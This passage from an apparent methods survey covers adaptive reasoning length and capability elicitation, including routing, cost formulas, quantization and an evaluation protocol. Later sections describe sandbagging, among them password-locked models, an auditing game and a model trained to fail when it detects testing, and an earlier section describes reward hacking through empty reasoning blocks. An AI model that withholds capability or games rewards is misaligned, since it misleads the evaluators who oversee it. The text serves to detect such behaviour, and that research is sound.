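Lai and Nissim (2026), in *TACLer*, let the user choose the mode. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model both with and without a reasoning block, on mathematics problems matched to what it could already solve. The table compares its AIME 2024 results with those of the model it started from and AdaptThink.

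| Model | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, reasoning on | 27.7% | 12,306 |
| AdaptThink | 34.8% | 9,279 |
| TACLer, reasoning off | 39.6% | 6,056 |
| TACLer, reasoning on | 42.1% | 6,868 |

The training improved the model's mathematics as well as shortening its output, so the gain isn't due to better length control alone. The model still averages 6,056 tokens in the mode without a reasoning block. Rewarding a model for skipping the block can encourage such long replies, because the model can earn the reward by leaving the block empty and then reason in its reply. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) addresses the problem of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what its developers intended, when training models to choose their own mode.

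### Judging an answer before reasoning about it

A model that chooses its own reasoning length has to estimate, before reasoning, how reliable its first answer would be. It also has to estimate whether reasoning would improve that answer, since reasoning can't supply a fact missing from the weights.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them without reasoning. The models' stated predictions barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.73 after the researchers trained the models for this task and read the predictions from the models' internal state.

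On topics unlike those in the training, the predictions mostly followed how consistently the model would choose the same option, whether or not that option was correct. The study measures consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.94 and each of the other three 0.02. Its accuracy is 2%, but its consistency is 0.79. A router that relied on this signal would skip reasoning on a question that the model almost always gets wrong.

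Larger models also overestimate their chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks, with reasoning off. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. *Blind Spots* (2026) found the same bias in predictions about command-line tasks. On the harder of its two benchmarks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

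An overconfident model can still be useful for routing if it is more confident on the questions it gets right, because the tester can set the threshold to allow for its overconfidence. Cao and colleagues found that confidence predicted correctness both before and after an attempt, but the nine models they tested did not consistently reason longer when less confident.

The researchers therefore made the decision outside the model. They used 100 separate questions to fit a rule that predicts from both confidence scores whether an answer is right. If the rule predicts an error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tries again. It sees its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not the earlier reasoning, because that might lead it to repeat the mistake. If it makes several attempts, a final step selects one.

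Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. On the hard programming problems it rose from 55.0% to 74.6%, while on the easy ones it fell from 95.4% to 94.7%. This is good evidence that the model's confidence is useful, but the rule relies partly on confidence after a full attempt, so the result doesn't show that the model can make the decision before it starts.

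### When more reasoning is worth its cost

Let p₀ be the chance that the current answer is right, p₁ the chance after more reasoning, c the cost of that reasoning and V the value of a correct answer. More reasoning pays if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c

Suppose 4,000 more tokens cost $0.04 and raise accuracy from 70% to 74%. Dividing the cost by the 0.04 gain in accuracy gives $1, so the extra tokens are worth buying when a correct answer is worth more than $1. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price of $40 per million tokens, they would cost $0.16, and a correct answer would have to be worth more than $4. If a wrong answer does harm, the value of a correct answer should include the value of avoiding that harm.

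The same calculation works for whole methods. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, a single attempt cost $0.29 per question and their retry method cost $0.78. The retry method raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points for the extra $0.49, so it is worth using when a correct answer is worth more than about $5.70. Four attempts with aggregation cost $1.42 and scored lower than the retry method, so they were a worse choice whatever a correct answer was worth.

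A rule that checks only the next block of tokens can stop too soon. On a long problem, 4,000 more tokens may add nothing to accuracy while 12,000 add 20 percentage points. The 12,000 tokens would cost $0.12, which is justified if a correct answer is worth more than $0.60. Overconfidence can also make a model stop too soon. A model that estimates its current accuracy at 95% can expect to gain at most 5 points. If the next block costs $0.04, the model will stop unless a correct answer is worth at least $0.80, even if its true accuracy is 50%.

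The gain from reasoning also depends on how accurate a model is without it, because better direct answers leave less for reasoning to add. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) recommends reasoning only when the predicted gain passes a threshold. It also improves direct answers, with little extra compute, by telling models to answer first and then justify the answer. On AMC 8, a school mathematics competition, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 19.8% to 28.7%. The justification comes after the answer, so the gain must come from the instruction itself.

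### How saving tokens can hide a capability

A method tuned for cost misses rare successes that are too expensive, but an evaluator may be looking for them. Suppose a model never solves a certain kind of task with short reasoning, and 4,000 more tokens let it solve 1% of them. At $0.04 per attempt, each success costs $4, so a service that values a correct answer at $1 should stop early. An evaluator could run 200 tasks for $8, expect about two successes, and learn that the model can sometimes do the task, which is far more important than the $8 if the capability is dangerous.

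Average scores can hide the loss. With L1, Qwen3-8B's accuracy barely changed on the easy half of *OptimalThinkingBench* (98.1% before, 97.5% after) but fell 13 points on the hard half, so a developer who tested only easy questions would miss the drop. Routers can also keep a model from recalling facts it knows, because a short factual question looks easy even when the model needs reasoning to recall the answer.

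A tester can bypass a router or an early-stopping rule if the interface allows it. Trained length control is harder to remove because it is in the weights, and a larger token budget won't help if the model has learned to stop well before reaching it. To check whether the model fails because it stops too soon, the tester can force the trace to continue or test the version from before the length training.

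## Running an elicitation or restoration study across reasoning lengths

A low test score can have four causes. The capability may be absent, or it may be present but hard to reach under the test's conditions. Later training, compression or deliberate removal of knowledge may have damaged it. Or the model may be withholding it, which researchers call sandbagging. Each cause should produce a somewhat different pattern of scores across reasoning lengths.

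| Cause | Expected pattern | What else could produce that pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Close to guessing at every length | A token budget too small for the problem, or a model that is withholding |
| Hard to reach | Low without reasoning, then a rise that levels off | Damage that mainly affects direct answers |
| Damaged | Below the earlier version at every length, or level with it only when reasoning is long | An update that changed how long the model reasons |
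| Withheld | Little change with length, but a large change with the prompt or context | A new prompt that simply suits the model better |

Different causes can produce the same pattern of scores across reasoning lengths, so varying length alone can't identify the cause. A model that scores 25% on four-option questions at every length may never have learned the subject, may have lost it in an update, or may be imitating a weaker model. If the score rises to 60% with long reasoning, the model has the capability in that condition, but the rise doesn't explain why it did poorly with short reasoning. To find out, the tester has to change something besides length, such as the prompt, the model version or, with access to the weights, the training.

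### Capabilities that are hard to reach or damaged

The knowledge profiles of Calderon and colleagues identify facts that a model stores but recalls only with reasoning. Models fail to recall some stored facts even when they reason. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason about facts in their weights. On questions that reversed a learned fact, the models scored well above chance by proposing answers and checking them. But they didn't learn to reverse the fact directly, and their checking was unreliable, so they did much worse than when the facts were in the prompt. A model's failure to recall a fact with long reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't store the fact.

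*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models lose the ability to answer some questions during training even while their overall score rises. It addresses this by drawing answers from several saved versions of the model instead of only the last. A restoration study can use the same saved versions to look for lost capabilities, but it needs several answers per question from each version to avoid mistaking chance variation for forgetting.

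How quickly a model relearns a capability can help distinguish suppression from loss. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tests this on a network that learned an artificial grammar and then trained further with some of the rules deleted. The network soon stopped using the deleted rules, but its internal representation of them disappeared much later. In between, it relearned most of the suppressed rules much faster than a network starting from random weights. Once the representation was gone, it lost nearly all of that advantage and relearned some rules more slowly than a new network. The equivalent test on a language model would compare how quickly it relearns material with how quickly it learns similar material it has never seen.

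Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and can change the reasoning length a model needs. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compares 28 combinations of model and compression method and finds that those that lose the most accuracy also tend to have the largest increases in trace length (a rank correlation of −0.73). On one test, a model compressed to 3 bits per weight still reached 71.6% accuracy, but its traces averaged 6,800 tokens, 32% more than the original's. A 6,000-token cap would probably cut off more of the compressed model's attempts than the original's and make the damage from compression look worse than it is.

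A larger budget may not be the right correction, because the same paper argues that the extra reasoning contributes to the errors, so the tester should try shorter lengths too. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) finds that compression can also lengthen traces without lowering accuracy, and recommends reporting token use alongside the score. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) finds longer traces mainly in aggressively compressed models, especially smaller ones, and not in models whose accuracy barely dropped.

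### Models trained to hide a skill

An ordinary low score doesn't show a model's true ability, so it is hard to tell whether an elicitation method has recovered all of it. Researchers therefore deliberately hide a skill they know the model has. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes the two standard ways of doing this. One is to prompt the model with a reason to do badly and an instruction to do so. The other is to train it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password.

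The password method comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024). They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

For tasks with long written answers, such as programming, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. Reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no expert demonstrations, also recovered most of the hidden performance if the model's starting answers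 were good enough.

The paper also distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well with the tester's prompt, and possesses it if it would perform well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the skill itself. This definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues cite growing evidence that many techniques for removing knowledge only hide it, so a low score after removal doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

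### The sandbagging audit

Greenblatt's team knew which skill was hidden, whereas *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find out for themselves. One team prepared five models, and another had to say which were underperforming and on which tests. Two models underperformed. Cedar did badly on many tests, and Oak did badly only on security tasks that used tools. Both imitated a smaller model from the same family. The other three did not underperform, but the first team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

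The auditors first used transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal states. They classified one of the five models correctly and said they would be confident deploying only Cedar. They also suspected Yew, an honest model that was a copy of a small model padded to look larger. Yew did badly because it lacked the ability, but the auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size.

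Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden skills. The auditors tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses. Many prompts helped the honest models at least as much as they helped Cedar.

Written reasoning didn't remove the lock either. When Cedar has to count the musical instruments in a list of objects, it writes them out and correctly counts 11 with the password, but writes out a similar list and counts 8 without it. It had room to work through the problem both times, so a lack of reasoning tokens doesn't explain the error. With a longer trace, Cedar might only have kept imitating the weaker model. But this is one example, and none of these studies of hidden skills was designed to vary reasoning length, so there is little direct evidence on whether longer reasoning can unlock a withheld skill.

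Training worked much better. Many rounds of training on a single correct transcript from a stronger model restored full performance on the matching task in both Cedar and Oak, though the Oak result comes from analysis after the game because the auditors ran out of time. For Cedar, training on one task usually helped on others too. For Oak, training on other tasks barely helped on the security tasks, so a study that trains on the wrong kind of item can miss a narrow lock.

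### Recovering a skill by editing internal states

Researchers can also recover a hidden skill without changing the weights. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's hidden states when it was answering honestly with those when it was underperforming. The average difference between the two gives a direction v at each layer. While the model answers a question, the software sets its position along that direction to the honest value t:

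h → h − (h · v)v + tv

Here h is the hidden state, v has length 1, and h · v is the current position along v. The middle term removes that position, and the last term replaces it with the honest value. The edit adds no information about the particular question.

In one password-locked model, the position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the edit moved the position about 61% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero, a common way to remove a feature, stops short of that threshold and recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy. Across 11 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, setting the position to its honest value recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy, about the same as further training.

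The method also worked on a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to fail whenever the prompt suggested it was being tested. That model scored 85% without such a cue and 4% with it, and the edit recovered 99% of the difference. A score of 4% on multiple-choice questions is far below chance, which is good evidence that the model could identify the right answers and was avoiding them. This evidence is absent when a model imitates a weaker one, as Cedar did.

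A tester who doesn't know how to make the model answer honestly may not be able to use this method. Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs of honest and underperforming examples to find the direction, but in most of their experiments they got the honest examples by giving the model the password or removing the cue. The direction also differed between models locked by prompting, by training on examples and by reinforcement learning. The edit failed on models with a defence that disrupts the hidden state again on every forward pass.

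All of these results come from models that researchers trained or instructed to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to unlock than a model that withholds a skill on its own, which might perform well whenever it detected training and underperform elsewhere.

### Telling restoration from new learning

Training can teach a new skill or improve a weak one, so a higher score after treatment doesn't prove that the treatment restored anything. In the sandbagging audit, a single demonstration raised one honest model's score on graduate-level science questions by 10 percentage points. It also brought most models close to 100% at noughts and crosses. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the winning moves it had seen.

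The most helpful evidence that a model is underperforming comes from before it lost the capability. Taylor and colleagues counted a model as underperforming only if the password raised its score by at least 10 points, the difference was statistically significant on 100 samples, and the password contained nothing that would help with the task itself. A restoration study compares the model with its earlier version instead of comparing scores with and without a password, so researchers need to test both versions at every reasoning length.

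The recovered share compares the treatment with that evidence:

recovered share = (score after treatment − score before) / (known ability − score before)

For Oak, the password raised the score by 13 points and the demonstration raised it by 35, so the recovered share is 35/13, or about 270%. Removing the lock does not by itself explain a share well above 100%. The treatment may also have taught the model something, or the measurement may overstate the gain. The auditors trained for many rounds and kept the round that scored highest on the evaluation itself, which favours lucky results.

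Two controls make the interpretation safer. One is to give the same treatment to a comparable model that never had the skill hidden, and subtract its gain. The other is to record the reasoning length before and after treatment, because demonstrations with long solutions may teach a model to write longer ones, and some of the gain would then come from the extra reasoning. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training reasoning models on another model's transcripts could disrupt their own way of reasoning.

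### The procedure

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), the UK institute AISI asks its researchers to set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot and keep test data from leaking into the tuning. The researchers report negative results as well as positive ones. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, builds on this protocol and adds detail on how to divide the data. The steps below apply the advice from both documents to reasoning length.

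1. Define the capability and the claim. "The model can solve these problems under some conditions", "the model solves them in ordinary use" and "the update removed the ability" need different evidence. A written plan, such as the one that Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, provide a protocol for, makes it harder to change the claim after seeing the results.
2. Sort the items by the skill they need, such as recalling a fact, working through dependent steps or ignoring a distraction. Do this before seeing any scores. Otherwise an item may end up in the group where its result looks best.
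3. Divide each type at random into a selecting half and a reporting half, and set aside a few extra items for trying out prompts. NAAIMES suggests two to five exploratory items and warns that tuning on the items used for the final score is one of the most common and serious mistakes.
4. Run a pilot from no reasoning, or the lowest setting the model allows, up to a large token budget. Spacing the budgets by a factor of four covers a wide range in a few runs.
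5. Verify the conditions by checking for visible working in the short condition, unfinished attempts in the long one, and an actual difference in length on each item type.
6. Fix obvious failures, such as a misread answer format, and tune the prompt separately at each length. A prompt tuned only at one length would give that length an unfair advantage. The scoring rules have to stay the same throughout.
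7. Choose a length for each item type on the selecting half. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, extend the budget and repeat.
8. Run the chosen lengths once on the reporting half, along with the best single length for comparison.

NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. A study that tunes many prompts may need that much tuning data. But with 200 items of one type, a 20% share leaves only 40 for the final score, so a result near 63% would have a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. An even split would reduce the standard error to 4.8 points.

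If the cause of a low score is still unclear after these steps, the tester can add the treatments described above, such as further training on demonstrations, and run each at the same reasoning lengths. If the lengths differ, longer reasoning could cause a gain that the tester credits to the treatment.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 200 items of each of three types and runs each item once at four reasoning lengths, with these invented results:

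| Item type | None | 1k tokens | 4k tokens | 16k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 62% | 64% | 63% |
| Multi-step | 20% | 55% | 70% | 78% |
| Distractor counting | 98% | 94% | 90% | 86% |
| Average | 56.0% | 70.3% | 74.7% | 75.7% |

The best single length is 16k tokens, with an average of 75.7%. Choosing the best length for each type gives 64%, 78% and 98%, which average 80.0%. Nearly all of the 4.3-point gain comes from the counting items, where turning reasoning off adds 12 points. Recall items gain one point from using their best length, and multi-step items gain nothing because 16k tokens is already their best length.

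Sampling error can't separate the last three recall scores. The standard error of a score p on n items is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is about 3.4 percentage points here, so the 95% interval around 64% runs from 57% to 71%. Comparing the same items at different lengths is more sensitive but doesn't help enough. The model answered 124, 128 and 126 recall items correctly, so the largest difference is four items. The strongest case for a real difference is that exactly four items changed and all of them improved. If each change were equally likely to go either way, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. Any further changes in both directions would weaken the evidence. The rise from 50% to 62%, by contrast, is about 2.4 times its standard error even without matching the items, so some reasoning probably does help recall.

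Picking the highest of several similar scores also inflates the result. If the true recall score were 63% at all three lengths and their errors were independent, the highest of the three would average about 66%. Running the same items at each length reduces this inflation because the errors are then partly shared. If half of the error variance is shared, the inflation falls from 2.9 points to about 2.0.

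The split into halves removes this inflation from the final score. One way the 200 items of each type could divide is as follows:

| | Chosen length | Selecting half | Reporting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 4k | 67% | 61% |
| Multi-step | 16k | 80% | 76% |
| Distractor counting | None | 98% | 98% |
| Average with a length per type | – | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| Average with 16k for every type | 16k | 76.3% | 75.0% |

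The score to report is 78.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 83%. The 81.7% score is inflated by the chance variation that made 4k look best for recall. Choosing a length for each type still beats the best single length, but by 3.3 points instead of 4.3.

When scores at several lengths are too close to separate, the tester can sensibly choose the shortest, as long as they adopt that rule before seeing the scores. For recall, that would be 1k tokens. The score on multi-step items rose by 15 points from 1k to 4k and by 8 from 4k to 16k, so the next step is to run 64k tokens on the selecting half. McFadyen and colleagues point out that if performance is still rising at the end of the tested range, the evaluation has measured only part of what the model can achieve.

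Repeated runs would narrow the intervals by averaging out randomness in the model's answers, but only more items would reduce the error from having a limited set of them. NIST, the US standards institute, used a statistical model to separate these sources of variation in the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. Its method also estimates each item's difficulty, which could show whether long reasoning helps mainly on harder items.

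### Best achievable score and ordinary use

The 78.3% in the example is an estimate of what the model can achieve when someone sorts the questions by type and sets the reasoning length for each type, which an ordinary user doesn't do. If the model's default behaviour resembled the 4k condition, that user would see something closer to 74.7%, or less if some questions came with long documents that shortened the reasoning.

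The score also depends on the mix of questions. If 70% of real questions were recall, 20% multi-step and 10% counting with distractors, the model would score 67.8% in the 4k condition. Measuring performance in ordinary use therefore requires realistic prompts, the default settings and each question type in the proportion found in real use.

Even the best achievable score depends on who is eliciting it. AISI notes that malicious users differ in their elicitation skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A study of dangerous capabilities should say which kind of user its token budget and methods represent. Counting an item as solved if the model gets it right at any of the four lengths would give an even higher score, but this is a form of pass@k, and lucky guesses raise it in the same way.

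### What the report must state

*Audit Cards* (2025) lists six kinds of information that an evaluation report should contain: who carried out the evaluation, its scope, its methods, the evaluators' access to the model, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it. A study across reasoning lengths also needs to give:

- the capability, the exact claim, and whether the score represents the best achievable performance or ordinary use
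- the model version, the company serving it and whether its safeguards were on, since NAAIMES warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities
- the reasoning setting in each condition, the number of tokens the model actually used and the number of unfinished attempts
- how the tester sorted and divided the items, and how many of each type were in each half
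- every prompt, length and treatment the tester tried, including those that didn't help
- the score for each item type at each length, with its uncertainty and the number of items that changed in each direction
- whether any score was still rising at the largest budget
- for a restoration claim, the evidence that the model once had the capability, what the treatment could have taught it, and the gain from the same treatment in a control model
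- which of the four causes the results rule out and which remain possible
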